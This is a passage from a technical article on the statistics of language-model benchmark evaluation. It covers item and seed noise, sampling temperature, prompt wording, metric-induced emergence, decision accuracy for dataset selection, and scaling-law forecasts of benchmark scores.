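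Scores also fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints of a single run, which can change the order of models on a benchmark.

### Test items

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that its designers could have asked. If a model gets a share $p$ of $N$ unrelated items right, giving one answer to each, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

An accuracy of 60% on 500 items has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 500}$, or 2.2 percentage points. For 50% on 30 items, the standard error is 9.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 56% to 64% in the first case and from about 32% to 68% in the second.

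The gap between two models' scores is more uncertain than either score alone. If the models answer different items, the variances of their scores add. Two models that score about 60% on 500 items each must then differ by about 6 points for the gap to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Testing both models on the same items usually reduces this figure. Some items are hard for every model, and a test that happens to contain many of them lowers both scores together, leaving the gap much the same. In symbols,

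$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B),$$

and the covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same items.

Suppose a small model gets 300 of 500 items right and a large one gets 320, a gap of 4 points. An analysis that ignores the pairing gives a standard error of 3.1 points, so the gap isn't significant. If the large model alone is right on 40 items and the small model alone on 20, the paired standard error is 1.5 points and the gap is significant. If those counts were 100 and 80 instead, the paired standard error would be 2.7 points and the gap would not be significant. A researcher therefore needs the results for each item, since the two accuracies are the same in both cases.

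Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the paired standard error is often close to the standard error of one model's score. The gain is larger if each model also answers every item many times. Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, assume models that solve about half of them:

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) |
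|---|---|---|
| Different items, one answer each | 6 | 11 |
| Different items, many answers each | 4 | 8 |
| Same items, one answer each | 4 | 8 |
| Same items, many answers each | 1–2 | 2–4 |

These gains may be smaller between models of very different sizes. Wang focused on pairs with similar accuracy, and models with similar accuracy tend to succeed on the same items. Item difficulty may be less correlated between a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter one.

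The standard error formula also assumes that the items are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage or the same question translated into several languages. Miller recalculated standard errors with each group of related questions as the unit. They were three times as large as the simple formula gives on DROP, a reading test, and almost twice as large on MGSM, a set of translated maths problems. The same correction applies to interpretability metrics when researchers build hundreds of prompts from a few templates or take thousands of activations from a few documents.

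Published error bars are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, so the correct ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. The remedies are not new. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, notes that every statistical routine in the library is decades old.

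Comparing many sizes also produces false positives. The eight Pythia sizes form 28 pairs, and if size had no effect, one or two would still differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six open models on 1,497 questions and concluded that a ranking is sound only if the analysis accounts for both the number of comparisons and the fact that the models answered the same questions. Someone who only wants to know whether scores rise with size can avoid most of this problem by testing one slope across all the sizes.

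Item noise and training noise need separate measurements. Wang examined pairs of models that differed only in training seed. If the seed had no effect beyond item noise, 5% of pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. More than 5% did on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and fewer did on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. The spread between seeds can therefore be larger or smaller than the standard error from the items.

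### Sampling settings

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, its answers vary from run to run, and a number called the evaluation seed determines which answers it gives.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, measured this variation in four sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a family of reasoning models. One test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. They ran each model on it 64 times, then tried 16 fixed evaluation seeds, averaging 16 runs per seed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

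| Size | Average of 64 runs | Lowest and highest single run | Lowest and highest fixed seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.2 | 20.0–43.3 | 18.3–36.7 |
| 7B | 54.4 | 36.7–70.0 | 41.7–65.0 |
| 14B | 69.2 | 56.7–80.0 | 58.1–76.2 |
| 32B | 71.8 | 60.0–83.3 | 66.7–75.0 |

Average scores rise with model size, but a single run of each model can easily give the wrong order. When every 14B run is compared with every 32B run, the 14B model scores higher in 29% of pairs and ties in 17%. With a fixed seed, the best 14B result beats every 32B result. Using the same seed for both sizes doesn't always give the right order either, since the 7B model still beat the 14B model on two of the 16 seeds.

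Averaging 16 runs helped less than one might expect, because runs with the same seed mostly repeat the same answers. For the 1.5B model, the score settled after the first run in 37 of 48 cases. Repeated runs should each use a new seed.

Zhu and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to estimate a score to within 1 point with 90% confidence. If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs,

$$K \ge \left(\frac{1.645\,s}{1}\right)^2,$$

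with $s$ in percentage points. The answer was between 69 and 116 runs for the two AIME tests they used, and between 14 and 28 for GPQA Diamond, which has 198 science questions.

That precision applies only to those questions. For the 14B model on AIME 2024, the standard deviation between runs was 5.2 points. The formula for a single run gives a total standard error of 8.4 points, so the choice of problems contributes $\sqrt{8.4^2 - 5.2^2}$, or about 6.6 points, which repeated runs cannot remove. The 32B model's small lead is more convincing because the model also led by 4.6 points on AIME 2025 and by 6.1 points on GPQA Diamond.

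On most tests, sampling a few answers per item gives most of the possible reduction in variance. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Compared with one answer per item, two cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, and the reduction can never exceed two-thirds. For questions with a one-token answer, a researcher can reach that limit without sampling by scoring the probability of the right token.

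Lowering the temperature also makes scores more repeatable, but Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise. On a true-or-false question, greedy decoding turns a 55% chance of the right answer into certain success and a 45% chance into certain failure. When difficulty is spread evenly across questions, this removes the noise between repeated answers but triples the variance between questions. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a difference between model sizes. A small model with a 45% chance of answering each question correctly would score 0%, while a large one with a 55% chance would score 100%.

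Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, and temperature often has little effect on the average score. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three models at three temperatures each on three benchmarks, and average accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of its value at the recommended temperature. Scores on individual items were less stable. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the rank correlation between one model's item scores at two temperatures was only 0.64. That model solved about 96% of the problems, so most items had near-perfect scores and their order was mostly noise. Temperature can matter even without sampling, for instance if a researcher uses it to rescale a model's probabilities before calculating surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is.

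Some metrics need many more answers per item than accuracy does. Yang and colleagues studied calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. They measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better. To estimate the chance of being right, they sampled 100 answers to each question. The scores and the ranking of confidence methods were stable with 100 answers, and often with fewer.

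Using too few answers makes calibration look worse than it is. If the true chance of success on a question is $\mu$, then sampling $k$ answers inflates its expected Brier score by

$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{k}.$$

With ten answers, this adds 0.025 for a question that the model gets right half the time and almost nothing for one that it nearly always gets right or wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that the bias is the same for every confidence method tested on one model, so it doesn't affect how the methods rank. But it does affect comparisons across model sizes, because it rises and then falls as models grow and a benchmark goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved. This could look like a real trend in calibration. Subtracting $\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)/(k-1)$ for each question, where $\hat\mu$ is the observed share of right answers, removes the bias.

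### Prompt wording

Seemingly minor prompt details can change scores by more than the gap between model sizes. Zhu and colleagues' standard setup for GPQA Diamond always put the correct answer first, labelled A. Changing the letters while keeping the correct answer first moved scores by up to 7.3 points for the 32B model and 12.3 for the 7B model. Moving the correct answer to another position changed them by up to 3.2 points at 14B and 8.6 at 1.5B. Because these effects differ between sizes, using the same layout for every model doesn't cancel them out. Shuffling the options and averaging over several orders is safer. Placing the instruction before the question instead of after it changed scores by 2 points or less in these four models.

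Giving each model size its best prompt is fairer in principle, but a small test can't reliably identify that prompt. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 prompts on three models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters, repeating the ranking with five random seeds. The models used greedy decoding, so the seeds changed only the sample of benchmark questions.

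With 50 GSM8K questions, the average Spearman correlation between two rankings of the prompts was 0.46, 0.67 or 0.76, depending on the model. With 200 questions, it rose to between 0.67 and 0.91. Even then, each model had three different winning prompts across the five draws of questions. Bad prompts were easy to identify, but the good ones scored too closely to rank. Du and colleagues describe the rankings as more stable on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but their figures show this for only one of the three models.

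If different prompts score best at two model sizes on a test this small, the difference may come entirely from the questions. Choosing the best of 20 prompts also inflates its score, because part of its lead is luck. A researcher can avoid this by choosing prompts on one set of questions and reporting scores on another. Averaging results over the same few prompts at every size removes the need to choose, and the spread between prompts shows how much the wording matters.

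### Can short answers reverse the effect of size?

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) makes a much stronger claim about prompts. Hakim tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion by more than 5 points on average. Three small and four large models then answered these 115 problems with the original prompt and with one that asked for a brief answer.

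The brief prompt raised the large models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. On two benchmarks the large models moved ahead:

| Benchmark | Problems selected | Small models' lead, original prompt (points) | Small models' lead, brief prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 34 of 300 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 of 300 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 28 of 300 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
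| GSM8K | 13 of 300 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 of 285 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| All five | 115 of 1,485 | 44.2 | 14.8 |

Hakim concludes that large models have superior abilities that long-winded answers hide, but the way Hakim selected the problems probably explains part of the result. Any model will fail some problems because of a chance interaction with the wording, and selecting problems on which large models did badly picks out such failures. The original-prompt condition in the second experiment reused the prompt from the selection stage, and both stages used greedy decoding, so the large models largely repeated their failures. Any new wording would remove some of these chance failures, and the gap would shrink even if length had no effect.

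Selection alone could even reverse the gap. Large models did better than small ones on 715 of the 1,485 problems and worse on only 115. If many of those 115 results were flukes, a new prompt would tend to restore the large models' usual lead. The reversals occurred on the two benchmarks with the smallest share of selected problems, where flukes could most easily make up much of the selection. They involve only 13 and 11 problems, and the large models' new lead on GSM8K amounts to one problem.

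The selection rule selects many problems by chance because so few of the models are large. Hakim's text mentions 11 large models, but the model list includes only four with at least 70 billion parameters, along with 19 small ones. With four models, one wrong answer lowers the group's average by 25 points, five times the threshold. If every model, whatever its size, had an independent 80% chance of solving a problem, about a third of such problems would count as favouring small models. Real models tend to fail on the same problems, so the true figure is probably lower.

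The choice of models adds to the effect. Hakim picked the large models for the second experiment partly because they showed the problem more strongly, and acknowledges that the reduction in the gap is therefore an upper bound. The small models' lead on the selected problems was 28.4 points across all the models but 44.2 points among the seven in the second experiment. If the lead among those seven fell back to the wider average, that would account for 15.8 of the 29.4 points by which the gap shrank.

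Scoring may also have contributed. The script marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find the model's final choice, and on multiple-choice problems only the brief prompt included an instruction to answer with a letter. Hakim checked 200 random responses and found that the script parsed 98.5% of them correctly. But parsing errors on large models' answers would be more common among the selected problems, because such an error makes a problem more likely to be selected.

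Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, give some evidence that selection isn't the whole explanation. BoolQ's original prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", so the new prompt changed the wording more than the requested length. If selection explained everything, the gap should have shrunk on BoolQ too, but it didn't. The brief prompt also shortened the large models' answers by 60% overall and the small models' by only 15%, which shows that the same instruction can affect large and small models differently.

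The published figures can't separate the effect of brevity from that of selection. One way to separate them would be to use half of the models to select the problems, then measure the gap on the other half with both prompts. Another would be to add a third prompt that changes the wording but not the length. If the gap shrank as much with that prompt as with the brief one, brevity would not be the cause.

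## Benchmark scores: when rankings of small models predict rankings of large ones

Even a benchmark score with almost no noise can misrepresent how ability changes with model size, because scoring rules exaggerate some differences between models and shrink others. Shrunken differences are a particular problem for developers who use small models to test datasets, because small models often score near the floor.

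### How a scoring rule can turn steady progress into a jump

Suppose an answer has five tokens and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The model's average score on exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, is then $p^5$.

| $p$ | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
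| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Raising $p$ from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 3 percentage points to exact match, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 30. If $p$ rises steadily as models grow, exact match stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this arithmetic to challenge a well-known claim about large models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer's team argued that the jumps came mainly from the choice of metric. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters $N$, as $(c/N)^a$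 for some positive constants $c$ and $a$. The probability of a correct token is then $e^{-(c/N)^a}$, and for an answer of $m$ tokens

$$\text{exact match} \approx e^{-m(c/N)^a}.$$

The rise comes later and is steeper when the answer is longer. The team acknowledges that token errors aren't really independent, but the curves closely resemble the published examples of emergence.

Multiple-choice accuracy has a similar effect, because a model gets full credit once the right option becomes the most probable and no credit before that. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises smoothly with scale but the benchmark reports only whether it has passed a threshold, so the result jumps from 0 to 1. Averaging over many items usually makes the jump more gradual, since items differ in difficulty. The average rises sharply only if many items cross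 their thresholds at about the same model size.

A small test set makes the problem worse, because a model with a weak ability can appear to have none. At $p = 0.3$, a model gets about one five-token answer in 400 right, so it has a 78% chance of scoring zero on 100 items.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in scores come from the choice of metric. They had four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. On longer answers, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed correcting, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

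They also examined BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks, and found that exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported there. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. The rescoring experiments are stronger evidence. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the team replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score, which changes gradually with the probability of the right answer.

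### Where the dispute over emergence stands

Barez and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not others. Researchers have observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations during a single training run. A scoring threshold can't explain a jump in a continuous metric, which has no threshold. Researchers don't yet know which of these transitions reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

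Even when a smoother score is available, the jump in exact match matters to users, because a program with one wrong token may not run at all. The smoother score is useful as an earlier warning, but forecasters still have to convert it to exact match, and that conversion is uncertain when token errors are correlated.

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a jump survives a change of metric, prompt or test subset, and whether a mechanism inside the model explains it. Changing the metric takes the least work because it requires only the saved outputs or probabilities.

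Scoring rules can also change the order of models. Suppose model A gets each token right with probability 0.9 on half the items and 0.1 on the other half, while model B has a probability of 0.6 on every item. Model B has the higher average per-token accuracy, at 0.6 against 0.5. But on five-token answers, model A's exact match is 0.30 and model B's is 0.08. Neither ranking is wrong, since per-token accuracy gives credit for partly correct answers and exact match does not. A researcher who uses a continuous score on small models to predict accuracy on large ones needs evidence that the two measures agree in practice.

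### Decision accuracy

The DataDecide suite, which varies both model size and training data, can supply that evidence. Magnusson and colleagues measured how often a small model picks the better of two datasets for a model with 1 billion parameters. They call this share decision accuracy. The calculation has three steps:

1. Train a small and a large model on each dataset and score them all.
2. For each pair of datasets, note which one wins on the small models and which one wins on the large models.
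3. Divide the number of pairs with the same winner at both sizes by the total number of pairs.

An invented example with four datasets gives six pairs:

| Dataset | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 52 |
| B | 40 | 54 |
| C | 38 | 49 |
| D | 35 | 50 |

The winner is the same for four pairs (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D) and changes for two (A and B, C and D), so decision accuracy is 4/6, or 67%. Guessing would give 50%. If there are no ties, Kendall's tau, another common measure of agreement between rankings, is twice the decision accuracy minus 1.

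The 25 datasets in DataDecide form 300 pairs. Magnusson and colleagues defined the true winner of each pair as the dataset with the higher average accuracy at 1 billion parameters, over ten multiple-choice benchmarks and three training seeds. In about 80% of pairs, the dataset that ranked higher at 150 million parameters was also the true winner. Training computation in this suite grows with the square of model size, so a 150-million-parameter run takes roughly 2% of the computation of a 1-billion-parameter run. Ranking all 25 datasets at the smaller size therefore takes about half the computation of a single run at the larger size.

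Decision accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation spent, but the amount of computation needed varied greatly between benchmarks. Small models could rank datasets on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the full computation. On BoolQ, the only better-than-trivial predictions came from partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves.

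Some apparent prediction errors come from noise in the large models' scores. For some datasets, the standard deviation between repeated 1-billion-parameter runs was as high as 2 points on most benchmarks. If two such datasets really differ by 1 point, the averages of three runs each will put them in the wrong order about 27% of the time, and a small-scale test that ranked them correctly would then appear to be wrong.

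Decision accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. In the example above, choosing dataset A costs 2 points on the large model, because B would have been better, but the decision accuracy would be the same if the cost were 20 points. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculated the largest loss that various agreement statistics allow. When a share $A$ of the pairs among $K$ candidates is in the right order, the loss from picking the apparent winner can be as large as

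$$(1-A)\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

of the score's full range, up to a maximum of 1. With 25 datasets, one wrong pair out of 300 is enough to reach the maximum, because that pair could be the top two with a huge gap between them.

This bound describes the worst case. Mistakes are more likely between datasets with similar scores, where the wrong choice makes little difference. Still, the bound is a good reason to report how much performance is actually lost by using the chosen dataset, alongside decision accuracy, and to test the best few candidates at a larger size before choosing one.

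### Likelihood as an early signal

Small models often can't answer a benchmark's questions, but the probabilities they assign to the answers may still differ from one model to another. Suppose a model trained on one dataset gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and three wrong answers 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. A model trained on another dataset gives the same answers 0.04, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01. Both models get the question wrong, so their accuracy is the same, but the second gives the right answer twice the probability.

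Magnusson and colleagues compared how well several such scores on small models predicted accuracy on the large ones. Scores based on likelihood correctly predicted the ranking of more than 80% of pairs on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. This took 0.01% of the full computation, about the amount needed to train a 10-million-parameter model. On the coding benchmarks, accuracy at small sizes had been almost useless for prediction.

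For the smallest models, the best predictors were the raw probability of the right answer and the total probability of all the answers, right and wrong. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total works, even though it gives credit for wrong answers, because it reflects how much text on the subject a model has trained on. This would also explain why accuracy became a better predictor than either score as the small models' training compute approached that of the large ones. Early in training, datasets probably differ mainly in how familiar they make a model with a subject, and later in how well the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

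On two maths benchmarks, small models scored by likelihood could predict the ranking of large models only when the researchers also scored the large models by likelihood. A high decision accuracy can therefore mean that small models predict how large models rank on the score people care about, or only how they rank on some other score.

Loss on generic text isn't a good substitute for benchmark scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that the two correlate poorly for small models.

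### Signal and noise

Whether a benchmark can rank datasets depends on how far apart their scores are and how much each score fluctuates. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned this into a ratio and tested it on 465 models of 14 sizes and 30 benchmarks. Signal is the gap between the highest and lowest score in a group of models trained with similar computation, divided by the group's mean. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, divided by that model's mean:

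$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|}{\bar m}, \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{s}{\bar c}.$$

Here $m_j$ and $m_k$ are the final scores of two different models, $\bar m$ is the group's mean, and $s$ and $\bar c$ are the standard deviation and mean of one model's checkpoint scores.

Suppose models trained on different datasets score between 36 and 44, with a mean of 40. The signal is the range divided by the mean, 8/40, or 0.20. If the last five checkpoints of one model score 39.2, 39.6, 40.0, 40.4 and 40.8, the noise is their standard deviation divided by their mean, 0.63/40, or about 0.016. The signal-to-noise ratio is then about 12.6. If the models' scores ran only from 39 to 41, the ratio would be 3.2, and a lead of half a point would mean little.

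Heineman and colleagues measured noise across checkpoints because this required no extra training. To check whether it reflected the noise between training runs, they trained 20 more models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between these runs ($R^2$ of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). A researcher with one run per size can therefore use checkpoints to identify noisy benchmarks. The correlation doesn't show that the two kinds of noise are equally large, so it doesn't justify using checkpoint noise as an error bar for differences between runs.

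In DataDecide, the ratio of signal to noise correlated strongly with decision accuracy ($R$ = 0.79), but neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. A low ratio doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, because the datasets might be equally good for the ability it tests. The signal depends only on the two most extreme models, so adding one unusually poor dataset raises the ratio without making the other datasets easier to rank.

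Averaging a model's scores over its final checkpoints reduces the noise. When Heineman and colleagues used 60-million-parameter models to predict the ranking at 1 billion, averaging at both sizes raised decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. On most individual benchmarks, decision accuracy changed by less than a point, and it fell slightly on five of the 16 knowledge benchmarks in their main results. These gains are modest, but averaging is still worthwhile because it requires only some extra evaluation.

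Changing the metric helped much more. Bits per byte is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. A five-byte answer with a probability of 1 in 1,024 comes to 10 bits, or 2 bits per byte. The table compares bits per byte with each benchmark's usual metric. The signal-to-noise ratios are for 1-billion-parameter models, and decision accuracy is for using 150-million-parameter models to predict the rankings of 1-billion-parameter models.

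| Benchmark | Ratio, usual metric | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual metric (%) | Decision accuracy, bits per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3 | 95.7 |
| Average of 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0 | 83.7 |

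These figures probably overstate the practical benefit. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same metric at both sizes, so the last column measures how well bits per byte on small models predicts bits per byte on large ones. For GSM8K, the table doesn't show that a developer could pick the dataset whose large model will solve the most problems. The DataDecide results on maths, where likelihood failed to predict accuracy, suggest that making that choice is harder.

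Heineman and colleagues also tried dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Using only 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full test, despite leaving far fewer questions. They suspect that low signal-to-noise ratios indicate poor questions. Of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors, they report that 10 are also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven, so the link is weak.

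### When the order changes with size

The 80% figure comes from datasets that are often variants of one another, such as the same web pages with different filters. The datasets in open-sci-ref-0.02 come from separate projects, and their order is more stable. Nezhurina and colleagues ranked the datasets by average score on 11 benchmarks after 300 billion training tokens, and calculated Spearman correlations between sizes:

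| Sizes compared | Six established datasets | Eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13B and 0.4B | 0.943 | 0.952 |
| 0.13B and 1.3B | 0.943 | 0.833 |
| 0.13B and 1.7B | 0.943 | 0.738 |
| 0.4B and 1.3B | 0.886 | 0.881 |
| 0.4B and 1.7B | 0.886 | 0.810 |
| 1.3B and 1.7B | 1.000 | 0.976 |

With six datasets, a correlation of 0.943 means that one neighbouring pair has swapped places. The lower figures in the last column are mostly due to MixtureVitae, which contains a lot of maths, code and instruction-like text. A developer who tested only the smallest model would have discarded this dataset, because it ranked eighth at 0.13 billion parameters, but it rose to seventh at 0.4 billion, fifth at 1.3 billion and fourth at 1.7 billion.

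Floor effects probably explain much of this rise. At 1.7 billion parameters, the MixtureVitae model nearly matches the model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, because of two benchmarks. It scores 0.39 on MMLU against 0.26 for the FineWeb-Edu model, and 0.49 on CommonsenseQA against 0.21. Guessing would give 0.25 and 0.20, so the FineWeb-Edu model is still near chance on both. On the other nine benchmarks, the FineWeb-Edu model leads with an average of 0.64 against 0.59. If the smallest MixtureVitae model was also near chance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, its scores on them couldn't yet reflect MixtureVitae's advantage.

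In the middle of this ranking, the choice of benchmarks therefore matters as much as model size. Without CommonsenseQA, MixtureVitae falls from fourth to seventh at 1.7 billion parameters, while the top two and bottom two datasets keep their places whichever benchmark is left out. Nezhurina and colleagues didn't measure how much scores vary between seeds or with the sample of test items, so some of the smaller changes in rank may be noise.

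Rankings based on continuous scores can also change with model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) varied how many times a model repeats a small dataset during training and found that the best number depended on model size. With text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 at 35 million parameters, but at 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions were better by 0.139 nats (the usual unit of loss). No floor or threshold in the metric explains this reversal, which occurred when model size little more than doubled.

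Training settings can change rankings even at a single model size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on each of two versions of a web dataset, one with duplicates removed more strictly. Slightly increasing the learning rate reversed which version was better, both on loss and on the average of five benchmarks.

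An approximation for one training step suggests why. If $g$ is the gradient on the training data, $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient on the validation text, $H$ the curvature of the validation loss and $\eta$ the learning rate, the validation loss changes by about

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g.$$

The first term is larger when the training data push the model in a direction that also helps on the validation text. The second depends on curvature and grows with the square of the learning rate. At a very low learning rate, only the first term matters, and it reflects how well the data suit the validation text. At ordinary rates, the second term can outweigh the first and reverse the ranking of two datasets.

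Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models with a very low learning rate. They ranked 23 datasets by validation loss, using a 125-million-parameter model to predict the ranking for a 1-billion-parameter model whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset. Cutting the small model's learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ raised the rank correlation above 0.95. But a model trained at such a low rate learns little, so its benchmark accuracy would probably be no better than guessing, and developers who want to predict benchmark rankings would still need a continuous score.

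In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) also blame poor tuning for much of the unreliability of small models. They trained models with randomly chosen settings, and 7.9% of those with 4 million parameters came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% of those with 134 million. Four or even 16 trials per size were too few to reveal a reliable scaling law, while 256 gave an accurate one. An untuned comparison of two model designs can thus depend largely on which one happened to suit the settings. They caution that their method is for comparing designs, and that comparing datasets probably requires different techniques.

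### Predicting the score itself

Developers planning a large training run may need to forecast its score as well as rank the options. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that related benchmark performance to pretraining loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 tasks (39%). On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend.

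Small changes in method also changed the trends. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used some of the same training data and gave the models more answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in a study whose models covered a narrow range of losses, and a clearer trend where the range was wider. Switching the text used to measure loss from web pages to computer code reversed which of two training datasets appeared better on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering.

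Five months later, a team at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy directly from training computation $C$:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $Q$ is accuracy, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. The formula has the same form as the 2023 model of emergence, in which the negative logarithm of exact match is $m(c/N)^a$. The curve that looks like an unpredictable jump on an ordinary scale is a straight line when $-\log Q$ and $C$ are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

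Krajewski's team fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K. A more flexible formula had an average error of 2.5 points but did better on six of the 12, so the evidence for this exact formula isn't strong. Predicting loss first and then converting it to accuracy worked less well, because the errors from the two steps compounded.

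These results contradict the 39% figure less directly than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues tested fewer and more established benchmarks, which didn't include BoolQ or CommonsenseQA. They used one consistent training recipe and fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. They also extrapolated only a short way, because at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, 6.7 times the computation means a model only about 2.6 times as large. Benchmark scores seem to be predictable over that range once models score clearly above chance, but there is much less support for forecasts made while models still score near chance.

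Most recently, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) extended the forecasts to whole training runs in *Universal scaling law*. They found that benchmark scores followed regular curves across model sizes after a suitable change of scale. For HellaSwag accuracy $q$, they used the logit, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. They also reanalysed DataDecide's models from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. For one training dataset, their curves matched perplexity, a continuous measure based on loss, with an average error of 0.3% to 1.3%, depending on the validation text. However, they fitted these curves to models of every size rather than forecasting the largest from the rest.

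They predicted the final loss of a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters to within 0.3%, using much smaller models and the large model's first three checkpoints. The prediction spanned a 130-fold increase in computation. The method requires a fixed number of tokens per parameter and learning rates that follow a set rule as runs get longer. It works best above a minimum size, such as 1 billion parameters at 100 tokens per parameter. This is strong evidence that loss is predictable at very large sizes when the training recipe is consistent, but the forecast didn't cover the model's benchmark accuracy.

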